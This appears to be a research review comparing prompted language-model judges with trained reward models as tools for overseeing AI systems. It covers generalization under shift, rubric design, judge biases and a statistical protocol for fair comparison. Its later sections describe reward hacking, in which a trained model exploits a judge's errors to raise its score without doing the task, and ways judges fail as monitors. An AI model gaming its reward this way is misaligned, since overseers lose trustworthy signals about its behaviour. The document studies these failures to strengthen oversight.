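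Training on legal data had mixed effects. Huang and colleagues built 39,000 pairs, mostly from judicial exams, and GPT-5.2 graded them using reference answers. They removed examples that closely resembled the benchmark, then trained two models, either with a scalar output or as judges that write their verdict.

| Starting model | Prompted | Scalar, 6,000 pairs | Scalar, 39,000 pairs | Written verdict, 6,000 pairs | Written verdict, 39,000 pairs |
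|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 68.4 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 70.8 |

Scalar training helped the weaker model and hurt the stronger one, somewhat like the results for small and large judges on FLASK. With all the data, training for written verdicts improved both models, by 3 and 5 points. But giving untrained Qwen3-8B reference answers raised its score to 82.3%, more than any of the training did. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved with reference answers, to 91.8%. Reference answers are available only where somebody already knows the answer, so they don't help with the tasks overseers most need help judging.

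The prompted judges also led in a small practical test. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 legal questions, and a judge or reward model picked one of the four. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, while the best Skywork model raised it to 52.4.

### Judges from 2025

Of these comparisons, only LegalRewardBench includes prompted judges from 2026. LitBench's best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from 2025, as do the newest judges in the WritingPreferenceBench and RewardBench 2 results, which are from the generation of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

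Prompted judges have since improved, at least in law. On the legal pairs, GPT-4o scored 74.6%, GPT-4.1 79.0%, GPT-5.2 80.5% and GPT-5.5 83.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost 6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gain of that size on RewardBench 2 would exceed Skywork's 4.6-point lead over Gemini, although progress in law may not carry over to safety or to following precise instructions.

The results on taste may hold for longer. On WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy, so a newer model that reasons better won't necessarily judge stories better. The trained models are dated too, and none of the Skywork-V2 models has more than 8 billion parameters. A fair new comparison would also need reward models built on larger and newer models.

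## Three explanations: instruction-following priors, weak training data, a ceiling on elicitation

A trained reward model may do no better than zero-shot judgment for at least three reasons. The model's earlier training may have already taught it the task, so that narrow training only does damage. The source data may be too weak to teach the right rule. Or zero-shot judgment may already use nearly everything the model knows about the target. All three can be true at once, but they predict different results when researchers change the training.

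If narrow training damages earlier learning, keeping the model close to its original state should improve its performance on the target distribution. Training should also hurt good judges more than poor ones, because they have more ability to lose. Probes should avoid this damage because they don't change the model's weights.

If the source data is too weak, a few target examples may be enough to change the result. Suppose the better response in the source data is always the shorter one. Preferring short responses then fits the labels as well as preferring good ones, and only examples where the better response is longer can tell the two rules apart. Training on the target itself should work well. Keeping the model close to its original state should help only where the original model already favours the right rule.

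If zero-shot judgment is near a ceiling, none of these changes should matter much, and even training on the target should add little. A ceiling can explain why training fails to help but not why it hurts, so there must also be another cause wherever a trained method scores clearly below the baseline.

### Feature distortion in image models

The idea that training damages useful features is older than language-model judges. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared full fine-tuning of image networks with linear probes, which train only a new final layer. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate than linear probes on data like the training data and 7% less accurate on the shifted data. The paper attributes this to the new final layer. While fine-tuning learns it, the layers below also change, and their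 features become less useful on other data.

A toy reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose responses have two good qualities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true value of a response is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with both weights already at their correct value of 1. A new final layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0. In the source data, only $x_1$ varies.

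A probe changes only $v$ and learns $v = 1$, which is right everywhere. Fine-tuning also changes $b_1$, and small gradient steps end at $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. Their product is 1, so the model fits the source perfectly. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the model gives $x_2$ a weight of only 0.79. It scores a response with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0$ above one with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, which is the wrong order.

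The paper's remedy is to train the final layer first and then the whole network. This was 10% more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning under a shift and 1% more accurate without one. Scalar reward models also start with a random final layer, so they could have the same problem.

Neither method in that comparison was zero-shot. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) did include a zero-shot baseline, because it worked mainly with CLIP, an image model that classifies pictures by matching them to written descriptions. The method averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models:

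$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

Under distribution shifts, the averaged model was 1 to 9 points more accurate than the zero-shot one. Fine-tuning had evidently taught CLIP something that also helped on the shifted data, and the averaged model kept that benefit by staying near the original weights.

GENIES gives the damage explanation less support. Clymer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that prompt-tuning is less likely than full fine-tuning to harm a model's representations, because it changes only the input. But on the extreme shifts, prompt-tuning did worse than LoRA, and Mass Mean Shift, which doesn't change the weights either, did no better. On the Raven puzzles, four of the five methods that failed to beat the baseline were probes, so damaged weights can't explain those four failures.

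### Representation anchoring

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether it helps to keep a reward model close to its original state. They studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset's own labels and used it to label more pairs. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those pairs as a scalar reward model, using a LoRA adapter. They repeated the experiment with two Qwen3 models.

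Suppose the weak model gives the first response, $y_a$, a probability $q$ of being better than the second, $y_b$, and the strong model gives it a probability $p$. Representation anchoring adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_a,\, y_b\}} \frac{1}{d\,T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \left\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_t$ is the strong model's final-layer hidden state at token $t$ of a response, and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the same hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model. The response has $T_y$ tokens, and each hidden state has $d$ dimensions. Le and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-4}$, a light penalty. If every number in the hidden states moved by 10, the loss would rise by 0.02. Anchoring added about 14% to the training time in the run they measured.

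The experiments used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training on one dataset at a time and testing on the other two of the same kind. The datasets differ in several ways at once. For example, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback while people labeled the other two helpfulness datasets.

Averaged over the 24 combinations of source and target across both model families, the strong model scored 73.9% without anchoring and 74.8% with it, compared with 71.4% for its weak teacher. Anchoring helped in about 17 of the 24. A strong model trained on the source's own labels scored 75.0%, and one trained on the target's own labels scored 80.2%.

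Anchoring therefore recovered most of the points lost to weak labels, but a gap of about five points remained even with the original source labels. That gap depends on what the source data contains. Some of it may reflect the habits of a particular group of annotators, which no method could learn from another dataset.

Le and colleagues also tried simpler ways to limit the training. The table shows accuracy after training on HelpSteer3, calculated from their reported gains over the weak teacher where necessary.

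| Training on HelpSteer3 | Llama, Anthropic Helpful | Llama, UltraFeedback | Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, no restraint | 54.4% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Adapter scaled down by a quarter | 57.1% | 69.2% | 55.4% | 67.3% |
| Early stopping | 56.8% | 70.2% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
| Smaller adapter | 55.8% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 64.1% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 57.1% | 72.9% | not tested | not tested |
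| Representation anchoring | 61.2% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| Dataset's own labels, no restraint | 61.0% | 73.5% | 58.4% | 71.9% |

Every restraint helped the Llama model on both targets, as the damage explanation predicts. The three simpler restraints made both of Qwen's results worse. Anchoring helped Qwen on UltraFeedback but left it below its weak teacher (59.4%) on Anthropic Helpful. Training on HelpSteer3's own labels also left it slightly below the teacher there, so weak labels can't be the whole problem.

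A method called SEAM scored much higher on that transfer, at 67.6%. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for a label before any training and the weak model then chooses the label, so the training data draws on the strong model's earlier learning. This fits the idea that the original Qwen model had already learned something useful for judging Anthropic Helpful. But SEAM scored only 64.2% on HelpSteer3 itself, and over all 24 transfers it did worse than training with no restraint.

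Le and colleagues tried three strengths of penalty for moving away from the original model, and the lightest worked best. Scaling the Llama adapter down by three-quarters left it at 52% on HelpSteer3, barely above guessing. Averaging may work better for CLIP because its original weights already form a working classifier, whereas a language model with a new scalar output layer has no zero-shot version to average with.

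Le and colleagues show that anchoring usually improves on ordinary training, but they don't report the accuracy of any untrained judge, so their results don't show that it beats zero-shot judgment. A rough comparison is possible on UltraFeedback, where Mahan and colleagues got 67.8% by prompting the same Llama model. The anchored versions trained on the other two helpfulness datasets scored 71.8% and 71.1% there, and the versions without anchoring scored 68.7% and 70.5%. Training probably did better than prompting in this case, although the test pairs were not the same.

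The experiment also can't show how much damage ordinary training did. A probe trained on HelpSteer3 labels was 0.9 to 4.9 points more accurate on the anchored Llama model's activations than on the unrestrained model's. There is no such result for the original model, so we can't tell whether the unrestrained model lost information or only gained less than the anchored one.

### Whether instruction tuning supplies the prior

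Some results from earlier experiments look like damage to a capable judge, such as the large Latxa model's loss of accuracy on FLASK.

But the useful earlier learning needn't come from instruction tuning. LLaMA-30B had none, yet its perplexity rule was right on about 78% of the Raven puzzles. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on problem solving. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base version did better in six of the eight pairs they list. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points lower than its base model with no examples in either prompt.

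These results are weak evidence about judging. Munjal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, which favours models that give varied answers, whereas a judge normally gives one verdict. They also made the base models start their answers with different words, but sampled the instruction-tuned models at random. Two base models have identical MedCalc scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying mistake. Still, the results are a reason to treat pretraining as part of the prior, and to remember that instruction tuning is also training and can make a model worse at other tasks.

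### Adding a few target examples

Clymer and colleagues tested the weak-data explanation directly. They replaced 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of the roughly 650 source examples with target examples, then trained LoRA adapters as usual. For most of the shifts they tried, six target examples were enough to change the result completely. These included the shift to sycophancy_mimicry, where the adapter scores below chance without target examples.

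Six examples could hardly repair a damaged network, so this result favours the weak-data explanation. But it doesn't show that the adapter learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction, because six examples may be enough to learn the telltale wording in the sycophancy data.

The shift from alpaca_short to alpaca_long was much more stubborn. The adapter kept preferring short responses even when 10% of its training examples came from alpaca_long, where the longer response is always better. (The paper also lists alpaca_long among the shifts that six examples transform, but its more detailed discussion contradicts this.)

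With 65 target examples among 650, preferring the shorter response is still right 90% of the time. The adapter can memorize the 65 exceptions and keep preferring the shorter response everywhere else. Clymer and colleagues suggest this explanation, and the training loss fell to almost zero, which is consistent with it. A developer who adds counterexamples therefore can't tell from the training loss whether they have removed the shortcut.

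Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* that target data also helped models that write responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and had it summarize news articles. A GPT-5-nano judge preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time. Adding news summaries to the training data raised this to 57%, and training on news summaries from a larger model raised it to 83%.

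Some of the last gain must come from the larger model's skill, and training on its output also made the summaries much less varied. On a milder shift, from engineering questions to cooking questions, the same changes to the data raised another model, OLMo-3-7B, only from 64% to 67%.

### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how far training on questions of one difficulty carries over to easier and harder ones. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks using the answers of thousands of language models and the Rasch model from educational testing. In the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability $\theta_j$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta_i$ correctly with probability

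$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2.

Kordi and colleagues split each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. As the gap in difficulty grew, the gains shrank and accuracy eventually fell below the model's zero-shot score, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. The pattern was similar in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, although the size of the effect varied. On ARC, a set of science questions, training made almost no difference at any level.

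These models answered questions instead of judging answers, but their failures otherwise closely match those of reward models. The results fit two of the explanations. The gains near the training level suggest that the models learned something specific to that level, and the scores below zero-shot mean that they also lost some ability during training.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were only weakly related to what models find difficult. A training set of questions that are easy for people may therefore cover a wide range of difficulty for a model. This could be one reason earlier studies, which mostly used human measures, found better transfer from easy to hard questions.

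How a model is trained matters too. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on photographs from ImageNet. Training on the hard photographs raised accuracy by 7.1% on similar images but lowered it by 14.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. Accuracy on shifted data stayed stable after training on easy photographs.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on hard problems could still solve easy ones, but training on easy problems didn't carry over to hard ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that difficulty mattered even less in on-policy distillation, where a teacher model corrects a student's own attempts. Training on grade-school mathematics and training on very hard mathematics both led to large improvements, with final scores less than two points apart.

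In reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, the model learns from text it wrote itself, which probably changes it less than imitating someone else's answers. If so, the smaller losses with these methods are evidence for the damage explanation. But these studies use different models and tasks, so the comparison between training methods is rough.

### Labels from unfamiliar supervisors

Source data can also be weak because its labels are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then trained a stronger network on the labels it gave to corrupted ones. On 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the stronger network was less accurate than the weak classifier.

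The distribution shift is between the images the supervisor learned from and the images it labels. The stronger network is trained and tested on the same kind of images, so the experiment is about bad labels and provides little evidence about how well a reward model trained on good labels transfers.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy is RAVEN, which has nothing to do with the Raven puzzles. It combines several weak supervisors and learns how much to trust each one. If supervisor $i$ predicts $f_i(x)$ and the strong network predicts $f_s(x)$, RAVEN minimizes the cross-entropy between $f_s(x)$ and the mixture

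$$\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1.$$

The training has two stages:

1. Give every supervisor the same weight, and train the strong network only on examples where all of them agree.
2. Use all the examples, and alternate between updating the network and updating the weights $\theta_i$.

The network tends to put its weight on whichever supervisor resembles its early guesses unless the agreement stage is included. With that stage, it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it never saw a correct label.

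On three sets of real-world images, the weak supervisor averaged 45.6%, ordinary weak-to-strong training 46.8% and RAVEN with three supervisors 51.5%. A strong network trained on correct labels reached 81.2%, so the network could do far better with better labels. RAVEN trains only a linear classifier on top of a frozen network in these tests, so damaged features can't explain the remaining 30-point gap.

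Jeon and colleagues also trained language models to be harmless, using supervisors that had learned only from helpfulness data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models had win rates of 61.4% with ordinary weak-to-strong training, 64.0% with RAVEN and 67.0% with correct labels. RAVEN's better weighting recovered about half of the win rate lost to bad labels.

### How much room there was to improve

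The ceiling explanation depends on the gap between the model's zero-shot accuracy and what it could achieve. GENIES measures the latter by target-tuned capability, and by that measure the gap was often large. On the Raven puzzles, capability was close to 100% and the zero-shot baseline was about 78%, a gap of some 22 points.

Some of that room for improvement may not be real, because the model may have learned to solve the Raven and ranking_logic puzzles only while training on them. After fine-tuning, even LLaMA-7B reached 99% on the hard version of the ranking puzzles.

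One of those puzzles concerns seven materials, A to G. A is the densest, C the third densest, D the fourth and G the least dense. F is less dense than D, and E is less dense than B. The solver must name the second densest. F must be fifth or sixth, and B must rank above E, so the answer is B. All the puzzles have this form, so a network could learn a small routine for solving them from a few hundred examples. A high score after such training doesn't show that the network had the routine before training.

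If LLaMA-30B could have reached only 80% on the Raven puzzles without learning anything new, the room for improvement would be 2 points instead of 22. A ceiling would then explain why the trained methods didn't improve on the baseline, but not why they scored 7 to 27 points below it.

Clymer and colleagues also point out that target-tuned capability doesn't show whether a model has a general concept of following instructions. They suggest measuring capability after training on diverse instructions instead of a narrow target, which would make it harder for the model to learn a routine for one kind of puzzle.

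ProbeDrift provides a clearer example of a low ceiling, at least for the probes it tested. On short answers with Llama-3.1-8B, even the best probe trained on the target scored only 0.06 higher than the answer's probability did, so even a small drop under a shift would put a probe behind. The actual drops were much larger, so the probes must also have learned ways of reading the activations that didn't suit the target.

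### Knowledge that models don't state

A low score from a prompt is not necessarily the limit of what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters hold without expressing it. For a question $q$ with correct answers $A$ and incorrect answers $B$, they define knowledge under a scoring method $S$ as the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly:

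$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right].$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal activations gives a clearly higher $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They scored the answers in four ways: the probability of the answer, the same probability corrected for length, the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and a linear probe. Asking the model was the best of the three output-based scores in every test, but the probe always did better. Its relative lead over asking averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

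In one example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's sampled answers and the reference answer include two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by the answer's probability got three pairs right, asking the model got five, and the probe got all eight.

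Some of this knowledge never appeared in the model's answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model trained on classical Chinese. Its perplexity was 2.4 times as high on invented historical events as on real ones, but its responses expressed more uncertainty on questions whose answers it had learned. The paper's explanation is that expressions of doubt in classical texts are often stylistic.

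These results count against a general ceiling at zero-shot judgment, because a prompt can leave a good deal of the model's knowledge unused. But Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions about the same four relations, so there was hardly any distribution shift. They also trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer. ProbeDrift suggests that a probe trained on different tasks would often lose its advantage, so an overseer without target labels would still need a way to find whatever knowledge the model may have.

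### Predictions and evidence

| Test | If training damages the prior | If the source data is weak | If zero-shot is near a ceiling | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a few target examples | Little repair | Large change | Little change | Six examples transformed most of the GENIES shifts tested, but the length rule survived 65 |
| Keep the model near its original state | Clear gain | Gain only if the original favours the right rule | Little change | Le and colleagues gained about 1 point on average, with large gains and some losses |
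| Leave the weights unchanged | No loss | Loss still possible | No gain | Probes fell below the baseline in GENIES and ProbeDrift |
| Train on the target | No loss | Large gain | Little gain | Large gains in GENIES, though some may be new skills, and small gains on ProbeDrift's short answers |
| Start from a better judge | Larger loss | No clear prediction | Smaller gain | The large Latxa model lost accuracy on FLASK and the small one gained |

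Weak training data is the best-supported general explanation. It also fits the judges of agent logs that learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, because their training data made this an almost perfect shortcut. It explains the probes' failure on the Raven puzzles better than damaged weights do, although nobody knows how much LLaMA-30B could have gained on those puzzles.

The explanation that training damaged earlier learning fits best where a capable instruction-tuned judge got worse after narrow training. Examples are the large Latxa model on FLASK and the Llama judge that trained only on reasoning problems and then scored three points lower on chat and safety than it had with just a prompt. In both cases, the training data contained little useful information about the target. Anchoring or weight averaging would be the obvious test of this explanation, but neither experiment used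 them.

A ceiling on elicitation is the most plausible reason for the small gains on ProbeDrift's short answers, but it can't explain the losses there. None of the three explanations accounts for the results on LIAR, where zero-shot verdicts also followed political leaning. The model's prior was misleading there, so restoring it would not have helped.

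## Choosing between a prompted judge and a trained reward model for oversight

An overseer usually can't tell in advance whether a trained reward model or a prompted judge will do better on unfamiliar cases. Trained models have beaten prompted judges on readers' tastes, for instance, but lost to them on Chinese law. Accuracy on familiar data isn't enough to predict which will do better, since Mahan and colleagues' Rationalizer kept improving on the data source it was trained on while its RewardBench accuracy fell. Prompting a judge takes little work, so every proposed reward model should have to beat one on shifted data before anyone relies on it.

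### A fair comparison

The test needs target pairs with known answers, which developers keep out of the training data and don't use to choose settings.

1. Prompt the same model that the reward model started from, which shows what the training added. Also prompt the strongest judge available, since that is the realistic alternative.
2. Fix the judge's prompt, its amount of reasoning and its number of samples before scoring any target pairs.
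3. Show the judge every pair in both orders and average the two accuracies. Guessing then scores 50%, as it does for a scalar model.
4. Report a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods.
5. Add a line for chance and one for a simple rule, such as picking the longer response.

Fixing the prompt in advance matters because choosing among prompts on the target data inflates the judge's score. Suppose a researcher tries six equally good prompts on 500 pairs and reports the best score. At 75% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the best of six independent scores would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Prompts tested on the same pairs share many mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still hide a modest gain from training.

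### How many pairs a 3-point gap needs

Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of target pairs and the prompted judge on 72%. If both judge the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree affect the gap. With $n$ independent pairs, a gap of $g$ and disagreement on a share $d$ of the pairs, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}.$$

If they disagree on 20% of pairs, a test with 350 pairs, the size of the GPT-4o part of JudgeBench, has a 95% interval of about 4.7 points either side. An observed gap of 3 points could then reflect anything from a 1.7-point lead for the judge to a 7.7-point lead for the reward model. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap, the researcher needs

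$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - g^2)}{g^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1991}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}730.$$

Among those 1,730 pairs, only the reward model would be right on about 199, and only the judge would be right on about 147. The researcher needs about 860 pairs if the two disagree on only 10% of them, and about 2,610 if they disagree on 30%. If the researcher tests them on different sets of pairs, each set needs about 3,390.

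Comparisons that share a question provide less information than independent ones. *Will the Judge Flip?* uses 1,802 comparisons from only 79 questions. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.1, those comparisons are equivalent to about 570 independent ones. The paper therefore calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

An interval of this kind accounts for the choice of test pairs but not for random variation between training runs. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained each of their reward models five times for this reason or a similar one. Comparisons of models trained against different judges need even more care. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rightly varies only the judge that supplies the reward, but training against a prompted Qwen3-8B judge with a single random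 seed gave a score of 0.594, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.662. A 3-point difference between two judges would be hard to detect in such a test.

### Criteria that people can read and change

The main attraction of a prompted judge is that its instructions are in ordinary language. Many developers now write them as a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as

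$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, has a judge score each criterion from 0 to 4, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and takes their weighted mean. Suppose a report scores 4 for accuracy, 2 for coverage and 0 for naming its limitations, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Its reward is 0.67. An overseer who decides that limitations matter as much as accuracy can raise that weight to 3, and the reward falls to 0.50.

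A comparable change to a scalar reward model would normally require new labels. People do find rubric criteria to correct. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train safer agents, compared a human-revised rubric with versions by three language models on 200 training examples. The human version was generally stricter, and the paper infers that revision mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or vague.

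A prompted judge also doesn't depend on a narrow set of preference labels. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare responses, using 6,766 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, the trained model scored 68.0%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, scored 88.1%. On the hard pairs, where style is misleading, the trained model scored 44.9% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%.

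However, DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, so this comparison doesn't show that the training was a mistake. On RewardBench, the trained model scored 87.3%, about ten points above what Mahan and colleagues got by prompting the same Llama model. An overseer who could run only an 8-billion-parameter model would probably do better on that benchmark with the trained version. The protocol therefore includes both a judge of the same size and a stronger one.

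### Order effects and contradictions

Prompted judges often change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, swapping the order of two responses reversed the preferences of four small open judges in 31.5% to 50.4% of 534 JudgeBench pairs. Repeating 100 of the comparisons in the original order changed no verdicts, so random variation can't explain the reversals. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60% to 69% of the time, while original verdicts that the swap reversed were right only 47% to 51% of the time. Running both orders doubles the number of judgments needed, but it removes much of the effect and lets the overseer see which verdicts to distrust.

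A judge can contradict itself in other ways. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to single responses conflicted with its direct comparisons in 23.3% of cases. This figure includes pairs where the judge gave both responses the same score but preferred one when comparing them directly. Equal scores are common on a five-point scale. In 15.2% of sets of responses, the comparisons were inconsistent with one another. For example, the judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C.

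Their remedy for inconsistent comparisons adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders. Suppose that with response X first, the judge gives X a probability of 0.50, Y 0.30 and a tie 0.20. With Y first, it gives X 0.25, Y 0.60 and a tie 0.15. Under the usual rule, this would count as a tie because the two verdicts conflict. The sums are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.35, so the new rule picks Y. This and a similar method for scores reduced the two kinds of contradiction to 4.4% and 14.9% and also improved the judge's accuracy. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which are less informative after long reasoning.

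### Preference for a judge's own outputs

A judge may rate its own responses highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three other strong models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own responses to those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time, but the three outside models preferred them 54.5% of the time, so by this measure it wasn't biased towards itself. Small models were much more biased. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 overrated itself by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The outside verdicts agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 examples, so a bias of two or three points is hard to establish this way.

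Rubrics don't eliminate a judge's bias toward its own responses. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They measured how often a judge passes a response that fails, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the average rate for unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of the others', the ratio is 1.5.

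For GPT-5 on coding tests, the ratio was about 20, but it compares rare mistakes, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges. Some other judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, were stricter with their own medical answers than with other models'. The bias was strongest in direct comparisons, and a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate it.

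### Shared errors and cases nobody can check

A judge can share mistakes with the model it oversees even if it has no preference for its own style. If both accept the same false claim, the judge approves it and training makes it more common. Choosing a judge from another family should help. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference often extends to models in the same family, but they also note that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A reward model built on a related model, or trained on its labels, can have the same weakness.

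Giving the judge new evidence may help more than adding another opinion. Chi and colleagues had judges check computer games for features that users had reported as broken. A judge that could only inspect the code identified 63.0% of the broken features. One that could also play the game identified 71.1%, with similar accuracy on working features.

Neither method is guaranteed to work where people cannot check the answer. A rubric can require a sound research plan, but the judge still has to recognize one. Good results on checkable cases justify some confidence, which should fall as the real cases become less like the ones tested.

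A trained reward model can also be faster. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, Xu and colleagues' trained model took 107 seconds, while sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113 seconds, partly because the hosted judge accepted only 200 requests a minute. The number of comparisons grows quickly during reinforcement learning. The paper's small training run, with four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, involved about 117,000 pairs, which would take almost ten hours at 200 requests a minute.

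### Optimising against a score

Accuracy on fixed pairs measures how well a judge ranks existing responses. Reinforcement learning searches for responses that the judge scores highly, including kinds that were rare or absent in the test pairs. The model being trained can learn to raise its score without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that earns 5 points more than any honest response, and all honest responses score the same. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include the trick, so it hardly affects the judge's measured accuracy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that objective is

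$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds of using the trick rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and the trick appears in 13% of responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the trick appears in 96%. A single exploitable error can therefore matter more than several points of average accuracy.

Fixed-pair accuracy was a poor guide in a study by Chi and colleagues. They trained a model to build websites, using either a reward model given only the code or one given only a recording of automated clicks and typing on the site. The code-only reward model matched 69.7% of users' votes on existing websites when it had the full code. The recording-only model reached 69.0% at best, and it did worse with the random clicks used in training.

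Even so, the model trained on recordings built working sites more often (88.5% vs. 81.3%) and wrote 35.7% less code. Each trained model scored higher on its own reward, so neither score alone would have revealed the difference. The working sites were similar in quality, and both rewards included a penalty for failed builds. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with quite different benchmark scores gave similar results in reinforcement learning, which supports the same conclusion.

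Prompted judges are open to reward hacking too. The survey of rubric-guided training describes reward hacking as overfitting to brittle rubrics, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a precision objective to reduce it. Before a full training run, an overseer can do a short one and have people inspect the highest-scoring responses. The overseer can also keep some checks out of the reward, such as build success or a different judge. If the reward keeps rising while those checks stop improving, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

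### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

An overseer doesn't have to choose one method for every case. Xu and colleagues use their trained model for familiar pairs and DeepSeek-R1 for unfamiliar ones. For a pair with features $\phi$, the trained model's uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi},$$

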